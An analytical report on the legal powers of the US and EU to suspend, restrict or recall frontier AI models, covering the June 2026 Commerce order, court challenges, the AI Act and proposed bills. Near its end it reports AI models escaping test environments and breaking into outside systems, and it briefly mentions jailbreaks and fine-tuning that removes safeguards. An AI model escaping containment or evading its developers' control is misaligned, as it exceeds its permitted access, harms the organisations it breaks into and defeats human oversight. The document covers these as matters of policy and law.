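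Several European politicians concluded that they should not rely on American models at all. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Stamos told The Verge that companies were signing backup contracts with non-US suppliers and setting up open-weight models. In August, five Democratic senators wrote in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (US Senate, 2026) that shares in a Chinese laboratory under US export restrictions had roughly doubled after the shutdown.

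The share price reflects investors' expectations, and Stamos was campaigning against the order, so neither establishes how many customers left. But customers still had reason to have a backup after 1 July, because Lutnick had kept the power to reimpose the controls. In a similar warning to developers, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary review.

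Against these harms, the government gained promises of earlier access and faster reporting, and a classifier that blocks one technique. The classifier added little security if attackers could do the same thing with other models. The promises may matter more because they apply to future models. But Anthropic had already worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years, so it is hard to know how much of this required a shutdown.

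### Whether the order slowed development

Chatham House objects that restricting a model around the time of its release does not slow the development of more capable ones. That was largely true in June. The order did not stop Anthropic from training models, and OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 while Fable was still offline. The main exception was that the first letter barred Anthropic's foreign staff from both models for two weeks. Rozenshtein warned that this could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards, and that a lasting ban would make it hard for American companies to recruit abroad.

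A longer ban might have had more effect, because Anthropic would have lost revenue that it could have spent on training. But it would have restricted only one company while its competitors carried on. To slow frontier AI development, a government would have to restrict training, or the computing power used for it, at several developers simultaneously.

Lutnick stated a narrower purpose, which was to keep two existing models away from foreign military intelligence. Cutting off users serves that purpose if the danger is a spy with an account, but it does not protect against a spy who steals the weights, which stayed on servers throughout the 18 days.

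## How the June 2026 order could be challenged

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export control law to cut off foreign users everywhere from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, aiming to keep the models away from foreign military intelligence. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this an unprecedented use of that law, and several legal scholars doubted that typing a question into a hosted model counts as an export. No court appears to have decided whether it does. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, and a customer that did sue dropped its case once the models were back.

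### The is-informed letter and its legal basis

Commerce usually controls exports through published rules that apply to every company, while is-informed letters are private and quicker. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has often used these letters to stop shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letter to Anthropic was far broader because it was not limited to particular customers or countries.

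Lutnick cited two provisions, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines. One is 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, which dates from *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). That rule carried out an instruction from Congress to control exports linked to foreign military intelligence. The current text, BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, lets BIS require a licence for "specific exports" if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or a few other countries, such as Iran and North Korea.

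A Canadian programmer has no obvious connection to any of these services. Commerce's best answer is that the rule also covers diversion, and that a Russian officer could open an account under a Canadian name without Anthropic being able to check. That might justify a broad ban on customers until Anthropic could verify who they were, but it does not explain why the ban included Anthropic's own foreign engineers, whose identities the company knew.

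The other provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security, and it isn't limited to military intelligence or to a list of countries. But Congress limited this power to technologies that several departments had identified together. A challenger could ask when the departments identified models like Fable 5, especially since Commerce did not consult other departments through a formal review before sending the letter.

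The order's effect inside the United States depended on the deemed-export rule, 15 C.F.R. § 734.13(b). The rule treats giving a controlled file to a foreign person in the United States as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. Giving the file to a French engineer in San Francisco, for example, counts as exporting it to France. American citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons under the rule.

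### Is using a hosted model an export?

Both provisions give Commerce power over exports, so the order was lawful only if Anthropic exported something when it answered a foreign user's prompt. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that lawmakers designed export controls for the transfer of an identifiable item from one party to another, so the controls are awkward to apply to a service that anyone can use at any time.

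| Possible export | The case for treating it as one | The case against |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | They are the technology itself | Customers never receive them |
| Use of the running model | Users could distil its abilities | Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules |
| The model's answers | Some could help people build or use controlled items | The letter restricted whole models and named no such items |

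Rozenshtein thinks export law applies most clearly to the weights. An order limited to the weights would have affected foreign employees who work with them directly, but no customers.

Commerce's earlier rules make it harder to treat use of the model as an export. In 2016 BIS explained that briefly seeing an item does not necessarily release the technology in it, and neither does merely having potential access to it. The Harvard Law Review essay applies this to Fable 5, whose users send prompts and get answers but never see the weights, the architecture or the source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreign remote access. Rozenshtein infers that the House thought existing law did not already cover such access. That is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes vote to confirm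 a power that an agency already claims.

Commerce's best reply is based on distillation. Anthropic had itself warned that Chinese laboratories were distilling its models, and a laboratory that succeeds gets much of what it would want from the weights. Harvard Law Review's essay compares this to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a hosted model a controlled release. The comparison isn't perfect, because a distilled model may be more useful to a rival than reconstructed source code, but it shows that Commerce has tolerated this kind of risk before.

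Rozenshtein also suggests that individual answers might be exports. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, which might include working code for a cyberattack. Anthropic clearly releases the model's answers to users, so this theory avoids the argument about access. But it would only support a ban on dangerous answers, and most of Fable 5's customers were asking for something else. To justify cutting off everyone, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from the rest, so the legal case would again depend on how serious Amazon's jailbreak was.

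Other laws would not have helped Commerce much. The US has used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most of its sanctions, to limit cloud services for Russia, but the act forbids controls on "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. The control-list entry for closed weights, 4E091, would have supported an order about weights, but Commerce was not enforcing it.

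Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the government had at least a plausible legal framework. Based on the arguments made since then, that framework seems plausible for foreign staff who handle the weights but much less so for customers, who were nearly everyone the order affected. A court could have upheld the ban for those employees and struck down the rest.

### Asking the government to reconsider

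The letter imposed a licence requirement, so Anthropic could have applied for a licence. BIS reviews applications under the military-intelligence rule with a presumption of denial, and applicants must include everything they know about any military-intelligence use. Anthropic could hardly have done this for hundreds of millions of customers it knew mainly by email address. An application for a known group, such as its own engineers or foreign Glasswing partners, would have been more realistic. The State, Defense and Energy Departments would also have reviewed it.

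Anyone directly harmed by a BIS decision can also generally appeal within the bureau, under Part 756 of the export regulations. The appeal must be made within 45 days and goes to the under secretary who runs the bureau. The decision stays in force during the appeal unless the under secretary suspends it. In June the under secretary was Jeffrey Kessler, who would have been deciding an appeal against a letter signed by his superior, Lutnick. Kessler defended the letter before Congress in July.

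Kessler gave that testimony at a budget hearing of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. According to S&P Global, he said the order had not needed an interagency review because is-informed letters follow a different procedure from licences. Commerce could therefore cut off every foreign user without the other departments' formal agreement, but those departments would have reviewed an application to let some of those users back in.

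Members of both parties were uneasy. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of public rules that apply equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. His question carried some weight because BIS wanted its enforcement budget raised from $122 million to $301 million. But the hearing took place about two weeks after Lutnick had lifted the order. The President has to notify two committees before amending the export regulations, but a letter to one company doesn't amend them, so Congress had no right to advance notice of the order.

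### What a court could review

People harmed by a federal agency's decision usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). It lets a judge set aside a decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if, for example, the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. This standard would have helped critics of the June order, who could have pointed to Anthropic's tests showing that other models could write the same attack code.

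The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), section 4821 of title 50, exempts export control decisions from the APA's main rules on public notice, hearings and judicial review. The Export Administration Act of 1979 also exempted Commerce in this way, and the National Academies noted that it was the only major export control statute to do so. The exceptions in section 4821 concern penalties. If Anthropic had kept Fable 5 running and Commerce had tried to fine it, the company could have demanded a hearing, but keeping the model running would also have risked criminal prosecution.

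Two kinds of claim remain. A challenger can argue that Commerce went beyond the powers Congress gave it, or that it violated the Constitution.

The argument that Commerce exceeded its powers is hard to win in court. In *Federal Express v. Department of Commerce* (2022), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, required FedEx to show a clear violation of the Export Control Reform Act, and FedEx lost. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company trying to get off the Entity List, lost a similar argument in the same court that year. A challenger to the June order would therefore need to show that using a hosted model is plainly not an export. Showing that Commerce had the weaker of two arguments might not be enough, and the novelty of the question favours the government. But a judge can decide what "export" means without seeing any secret evidence about the jailbreak.

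Constitutional claims can still be brought because section 4821 mentions only the APA, and the Supreme Court has been reluctant to assume that Congress meant to bar them. One possible claim is that the order punished Anthropic for publicly criticising the administration. Anthropic would have been the natural party to bring it. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as vindicating his earlier break with the company. The government could reply that it acted on a warning from Amazon, asked the NSA to check the warning, and lifted the order in 18 days.

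Another claim is that the government denied Anthropic due process, the fair procedure that the Fifth Amendment requires before officials take away someone's liberty or property. Officials set a 90-minute deadline and, by Anthropic's account, gave no details of the threat. Courts allow officials to act first and explain later in an emergency, so the outcome would depend on whether there was one.

Secret evidence is more of a problem for these claims. The government can show a judge classified material that the other side never sees, or argue that part of the case cannot proceed without exposing state secrets. Anthropic knew what its own model could do, but it could not have answered a secret intelligence report about who was trying to use the model. Judges also tend to defer to officials' predictions about national security, so it is hard to prove that a danger was too small to justify an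 order. That deference helps officials less when the dispute is about their motives or the meaning of a statute.

### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a small company in San Jose that makes drafting software for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that some of Legion's developers were Canadians working from Canada, whom the order would have excluded even if Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality. Legion asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek a preliminary injunction to block it while the case continued.

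Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, the emergency powers act and the APA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that the model and its answers were informational materials. The emergency powers act protects such materials, but Lutnick had not relied on that act, and the export statute has no direct equivalent. Section 4821 was a serious obstacle to the APA claim. Legion's strongest argument was therefore that Commerce had no power over access to a hosted model.

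Legion could show that the government had caused its loss, because Anthropic had received a formal order that threatened criminal penalties. It would have been harder for a customer to blame officials for the limits on GPT-5.6, because OpenAI had agreed to them. The extent of Legion's loss was more doubtful. Legion described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", and argued that it could never regain competitive ground lost during a suspension. But Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days before it was suspended, and Anthropic's older models still worked, so Legion would have had to explain why it needed Fable 5 to survive.

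Anthropic did not join the case. When asked about it, the company said it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the matter quickly. Lutnick lifted the order a week after Legion sued, and Legion then dropped the suit. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Her firm, Spencer Fane, published the comment in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

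### Why a short pause can escape judgment

Even if Legion had continued its case, the government could have argued that it was moot, because once Fable 5 was back there was no ban left for a court to cancel. Legion had lost time and perhaps business, but suing the federal government for money is difficult, so a company may have no remedy for a pause that has ended.

There are two main exceptions. Under the first, a court can still hear a case if the problem is too brief to litigate and the same plaintiff can reasonably expect to face it again. The Supreme Court has treated two years as too brief, so 18 days would qualify. It is less certain that Legion would face the problem again. Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. for Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable* includes a comment to Bloomberg in which Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, asked what would stop the government from doing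 the same to another company, such as OpenAI. That would affect Legion only if it used the other company's model.

The other exception applies when defendants stop the disputed conduct themselves, in which case they have to show that they are not likely to resume it. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken a man off its No Fly List and declared that it would not put him back on the list based on the information it then had. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this was not enough to end his case. Lutnick promised less than that, because his letter of 30 June expressly kept the power to restore the controls. Legion would therefore have had a good argument that the dispute was not over, but it withdrew, so no judge had to decide the question.

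### Anthropic's supply-chain lawsuits

Meanwhile, Anthropic was in court over a different dispute. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with it. Hegseth also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. On 9 March Anthropic challenged these measures in two courts.

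| | Federal trial court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Interim ruling | 26 March, for Anthropic | 8 April, for the government |
| Final ruling | 27 August, for Anthropic | 25 September, for the government, by two votes to one |
| Position in early December | Permanent injunction in force | Anthropic's request for a rehearing apparently undecided |

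These dates give an idea of how quickly a court might have ruled on the June order. The California court granted its preliminary injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued. If Anthropic had challenged Lutnick's letter on the day it arrived, a court working at that speed would have ruled on 29 June, one day before Lutnick lifted the order. Legion sued 11 days after the letter arrived, so at the same speed its ruling would have come on 10 July, more than a week after Fable 5 returned. The final rulings took 171 and 200 days.

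The D.C. Circuit's interim ruling, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), resembles the Fifth Circuit's decision on printable gun files. The judges did not consider who was likely to win. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, because it could not recover lost income even if it won. But they described this as a contained financial risk to one company, and thought the danger of forcing the military to keep an unwanted supplier during a war outweighed it.

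That reasoning would be weaker for an export order. Letting Legion use Fable 5 would not have made the military buy anything, and the June order harmed many customers as well as Anthropic. The government would instead have had to argue that the model itself was dangerous, and there was little public evidence of that.

In August the California judge, Rita Lin, noted that the government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum written after two of the three measures she was reviewing (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic had back-door access to models already running on military systems. Its conduct did not suggest that it feared sabotage. Days before his department blacklisted Anthropic, Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national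 security, and the department kept negotiating a contract with it afterward. Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had shown no urgency that would excuse acting without a hearing first.

Lin also held that judges deciding constitutional claims could consider evidence from outside the agency's own file. If other courts agreed, a company challenging an export order could submit testimony about phone calls and deadlines, or its own tests of a jailbreak, even though it could not sue under the APA.

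The D.C. Circuit majority saw the same events as a failed contract negotiation and found no causal link between Anthropic's advocacy and its exclusion. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the two courts also applied different definitions. The definition in the California case required an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. The D.C. Circuit held that, under the Supply Chain Security Act, it was enough that Anthropic could "manipulate" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant to protect the government from hostile acts such as sabotage, not to let officials treat an American company's openly stated restrictions as a security threat. The article warns that, on the majority's reading, a software provider could be a supply-chain risk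 just because it can cut off a customer who does not pay, an ability shared by every company that hosts a model.

On due process, the majority accepted that Hegseth could act first because the need was urgent. But it relied on his department having promptly told Anthropic its reasons and let the company contest them, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Lutnick's letter might fail even this more lenient test, since the letter did not explain the evidence behind it.

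The outcome leaves Anthropic excluded from Defense Department contract work, while the California injunction protects it from the wider ban. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to treat the exclusion as fully in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no question important enough for the full court.

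Full-court rehearings are rare, but the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) gives this request better odds than most because of the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The D.C. Circuit's decisions bind the trial court where Legion sued, so a new ruling on due process could affect how much notice and explanation Commerce owes the next company that receives such a letter.

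## The European Commission's power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act explicitly lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that refuse. It does not appear to have used Article 93 yet, but in early December it was planning formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. The US government's power is less clear, and lawyers disagree about whether export law lets it cut off access to a hosted model.

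### Models with systemic risk

The Act's strictest duties for model developers apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 operations, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

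Training takes roughly six operations per weight for every token. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25,

or more than three times the threshold. Because Meta released it before 2 August 2025, the company has until August 2027 to comply. For newer models the duties already apply.

The provider of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyberattacks. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, which may be before training starts. When it notifies the Commission, it can argue that the model is an exception, but it must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot base this argument on its safeguards, because the Commission regards them as a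 way of managing the risk rather than proof that there is none.

Publishing the weights does not remove these duties. The Act excuses providers of free, open-source models from some paperwork, such as technical documentation for regulators, because openness already makes a model fairly transparent. But transparency does not stop people from misusing a dangerous model, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Kimi K3 would probably not have qualified anyway, because the guidelines rule out licences that, like Moonshot's, require some users to sign a separate commercial agreement.

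The duties may not extend to people who alter a model. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes a provider only if they use more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion weights on 300 million tokens, as many as O'Brien and colleagues used in their attacks on filtered models, takes about 1.8 × 10^20 operations. For a model at the 10^25 threshold, that is less than a ten-thousandth of the required third. Someone who trained away the safeguards and republished the model would therefore usually not be a provider, and Article 93 applies only to providers. The Commission calls the figure indicative, so it could still argue that removing safeguards changed the risk enough to make that person a provider.

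### From an information request to a recall

The table is based on the European Commission's web pages *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*, which give the current text of the Act. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

| Step | What the Commission can do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | Ask for documents and answers | It must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline |
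| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model itself or appoint independent experts | The information is insufficient, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk; the AI Office first consults a board of member states |
| Structured dialogue | Discuss safeguards; make the provider's commitments binding | Optional |
| Measures (Article 93) | Ask the provider to meet its documentation duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | "Necessary and appropriate" |
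| Fine (Article 101) | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider acted intentionally or negligently |

An evaluation can go much further than the tests that outsiders usually run on a hosted model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure and lets evaluators ask for the weights, the servers and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. Evaluators can also make the provider switch off logging so that it does not see what they are testing.

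If a provider offers commitments during the dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the provider breaks its commitments.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask for new safeguards only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall has no such condition. Read literally, the article lets the Commission recall a model on less evidence than it needs to ask for new safeguards. A court would probably reject that reading, because EU law requires authorities to choose the least burdensome measure that works.

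The Commission can also act before it finishes investigating. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, the implementing regulation lets it keep a model off the market based on a preliminary finding that the provider broke the Act. The regulation sets no maximum length for such a measure. A provider could challenge the Commission's authority to impose one. The Act required the Commission to write detailed rules for evaluations and fines, but its articles on general-purpose models do not mention interim bans, so the Commission may have given itself a power that legislators did not grant.

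Under Article 93, the Commission makes requests, but a provider that ignores one risks a fine. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to any company with turnover above €500 million. A company with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

### Withdrawal and recall in the Act's definitions

Article 3 of the Act defines "withdrawal" and "recall" only for AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot, and not for the models inside them. Withdrawal is any measure meant to keep a system from being made available on the market. Recall is any measure meant to get a system back from deployers, take it out of service or disable it.

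Both definitions depend on what a measure aims to do, so if the Commission borrowed them for models, a provider could carry out a recall even though copies survived. The recall would also cover only deployers, the people and organisations that use AI in their work, and would leave out many others who hold the weights, such as hobbyists with a copy on a home computer.

The definitions apply directly when a company sells a chatbot built on its own model. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 gave the AI Office the powers of a product safety authority over most such chatbots, according to the Council of the European Union (2026). These powers include the corrective measures in the EU's market surveillance regulation, such as warning users, withdrawing or recalling a product, destroying it or making it inoperable (EUR-Lex, 2024). The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* adds that the AI Office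 can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The guide says these penalties also apply to model providers, but the Council's text describes them as part of supervising AI systems.

### A hosted model and a downloaded one

Suppose the Commission asked Anthropic to withdraw and recall Claude Fable 5 from the EU market, and asked Moonshot to do the same with Kimi K3. Assume both companies have systemic-risk duties for these models.

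| | Claude Fable 5, hosted | Kimi K3, downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider could do | Close EU accounts and refuse requests from the EU | Delete its own download page, stop its hosted service in the EU, refuse new licences to large hosts, publish a warning |
| What it could only ask others to do | Delete answers they had saved | Remove copies from other websites, stop running the model, delete private copies and altered versions |
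| How it could show compliance | Test requests from the EU that fail; usage records | Closed pages, copies of the notices it sent, and the replies |

Anthropic's task would be easier than it was in June, because the Commission's request would depend on where the company supplied the model, not on each user's nationality. Anthropic can estimate location from billing and internet addresses. Some users would disguise their location. The Act does not set a standard for preventing this, but a provider that blocked the usual methods would have a good case that it had complied.

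Moonshot would have the same trouble withdrawing a model that Meta and Microsoft had, though its licence would give it some influence over large cloud companies. The Commission could not simply use Article 93 against Hugging Face, because under the guidelines the provider is the developer who uploads a model to someone else's website, not the website. Product law lets authorities have online content about a dangerous product removed if nothing else works, but the AI Office has that power over AI systems, not over a file of weights alone.

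Since fines require intent or negligence, the Commission could hardly fine Moonshot for copies the company could not find. It could fine Moonshot for leaving its own page up, or for publishing K3 without properly assessing the risks. The threat of a fine for careless publication probably matters more than the power to recall a model, because it can influence a developer who still has the only copy. The threat is weaker against a company with few assets in Europe, because a fine might be hard to collect.

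### What the provider can contest

Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights that companies have under EU product law (*Article 94*, text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). Article 18 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) sets out those rights. The authority must state the exact grounds for its decision and tell the company how to challenge it and by when. It must also give the company at least 10 working days to respond before it decides, whereas US officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes in June. In an urgent case the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and review the decision promptly.

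A provider facing a fine has more extensive rights. The Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages, not counting evidence. The provider can see the documents that the findings mention. Its outside lawyers and experts can usually read confidential documents in full but may not show them to the provider, and neither they nor the provider can see the Commission's internal papers. The implementing regulation grants this access only once the Commission has sent preliminary findings, so a provider ordered to withdraw a model without facing a fine would have to rely on the EU Charter's general right to see one's file.

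The provider can also ask the EU's General Court in Luxembourg to annul a decision, and normally has two months to do so. The Commission might object that a request is not a binding decision, but the provider could answer that ignoring it can lead to a fine. The judges leave the Commission some discretion in technical matters, but they still check whether its evidence is accurate, complete and able to support its conclusion. US export law largely rules out this kind of review.

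Challenging the measure in court does not suspend it. The provider has to apply separately for a suspension and show that it has an arguable case, that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm, and that the balance of interests favours it. EU judges seldom treat lost revenue as irreparable unless it threatens the company's survival. They might be even less willing to suspend a ban on publishing weights, since publication cannot be undone.

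Challenging a Commission decision in court can take months, even under a fast-track procedure. In November 2023, TikTok's owner, ByteDance, challenged a decision that placed it under the EU's rules for the largest digital platforms. The court refused interim relief after 85 days and dismissed the case after eight months.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, which includes the General Court, reviews fines more fully. Under Article 101, it can cancel, reduce or increase them.

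### Why users would find it hard to sue

A customer who lost access to Fable 5 could not easily ask the General Court to annul the decision. Anyone other than the addressee of a decision has to show that it concerns them directly and individually. In the leading case, *Plaumann v Commission* (1963), a German importer challenged the Commission's refusal to let Germany lower its customs duty on clementines. He lost because anybody could have started importing clementines. A customer would face the same problem, because anybody can open an account with Anthropic. The EU has since relaxed the test for rules of general application, but a decision about one provider's model is not a general rule.

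Companies that build products on a model can complain to the AI Office that the model's provider has broken the Act. If a complaint leads to proceedings, the Commission must hear the complainant before closing them. These rules help companies that want the Commission to act, but the implementing regulation has no equivalent for customers who want the model to stay available.

Such a customer has two indirect options. It could sue the provider in a national court for breach of contract, and if the provider blamed the Commission's decision, the judge could ask the Court of Justice whether that decision was valid. The answer would usually take more than a year. If the provider brought its own case in Luxembourg, the customer could also apply to support it, provided the customer had a direct interest in the result. This option would not exist if the provider negotiated instead, as Anthropic did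 in June.

### The planned investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had got into the systems of three organisations during security tests, after a testing partner mistakenly gave it real internet access. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for digital technology, called a meeting of the scientific panel on 9 October, and the AI Office sent both companies questions on the panel's advice. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that each company received two requests and that the Commission had their replies by 24 November. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European companies, and how the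 two developers had changed their risk assessments.

On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, but that the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. It had therefore not yet gone beyond Article 91 with either company, and there is no public sign that it has used Article 93 against any other provider.

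The companies' main defence would be that the incidents happened during internal research. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Another exemption covers models that exist solely for scientific research, but it would hardly help a company that plans to sell its model. *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7* (gdpr.blog.hu, 2024) notes that a developer has to comply once it puts the model on the market.

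A Commission official told reporters that the Act does not apply during testing but does apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Act's text, because a developer puts a model on the market by supplying it to others in the course of business, and a model that breaks into a server has not been supplied to anyone.

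The Commission's own guidelines give it a better argument. They count a model and every later version its developer makes as one model, starting from the beginning of its main training run. If the escaped models were new versions of ones already on sale in Europe, the duty to assess risks would have covered the tests too. This argument would not apply to a model from a new training run, unless the company already relied on it internally to provide its products, which the guidelines also count as putting it on the market. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

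Even if the Commission won that argument, withdrawing a released model would not stop either company from testing an unreleased one on its own servers. To make the tests safer, the Commission would have to evaluate the models and then use Article 93 to ask for specific precautions, such as better isolation from the internet.

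## US bills that would authorise emergency orders and set review procedures

US officials have no express power to have a model withdrawn, as the European Commission does, so in June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export controls to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Three bills introduced since then, and a draft in the Senate, would let the government stop a model or make its developer wait for a review. None had become law by early December 2026.

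### SB 1047 and the copies a developer controls

California's legislature passed an earlier shutdown rule, state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, in 2024. It would have applied mainly to models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" and a written plan for when it would do so. The final text defined a full shutdown as stopping the model's training and the operation of every copy and derivative that the developer controlled.

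The last condition answered an objection from open-source developers, who had read an early version of the bill as requiring a switch for every copy. Nobody could build one for weights that strangers had downloaded, so on that reading a developer would have broken the law by publishing even a safe model. Wiener amended the bill so that the duty covered only copies the developer controlled. The final version dealt with published weights before their release, by forbidding developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, including through altered versions.

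Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Wiener won a seat in Congress in November 2026. His programme includes independently verified safety standards, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

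### When the FRONTIER Act would allow an emergency order

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. Section 8 of the bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could cover the whole model or only certain users, purposes or means of access. It could also stop the developer from training the model or using it internally, whereas the June order left Anthropic free to keep training.

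A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve the model in one of these ways:

- It gives help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
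- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". This is broader than "imminent" suggests, because a risk can be present today even if the harm would take years to happen. A Secretary could therefore argue that a model's ability to help with a biological weapon met the definition, without evidence that anyone was planning an attack.

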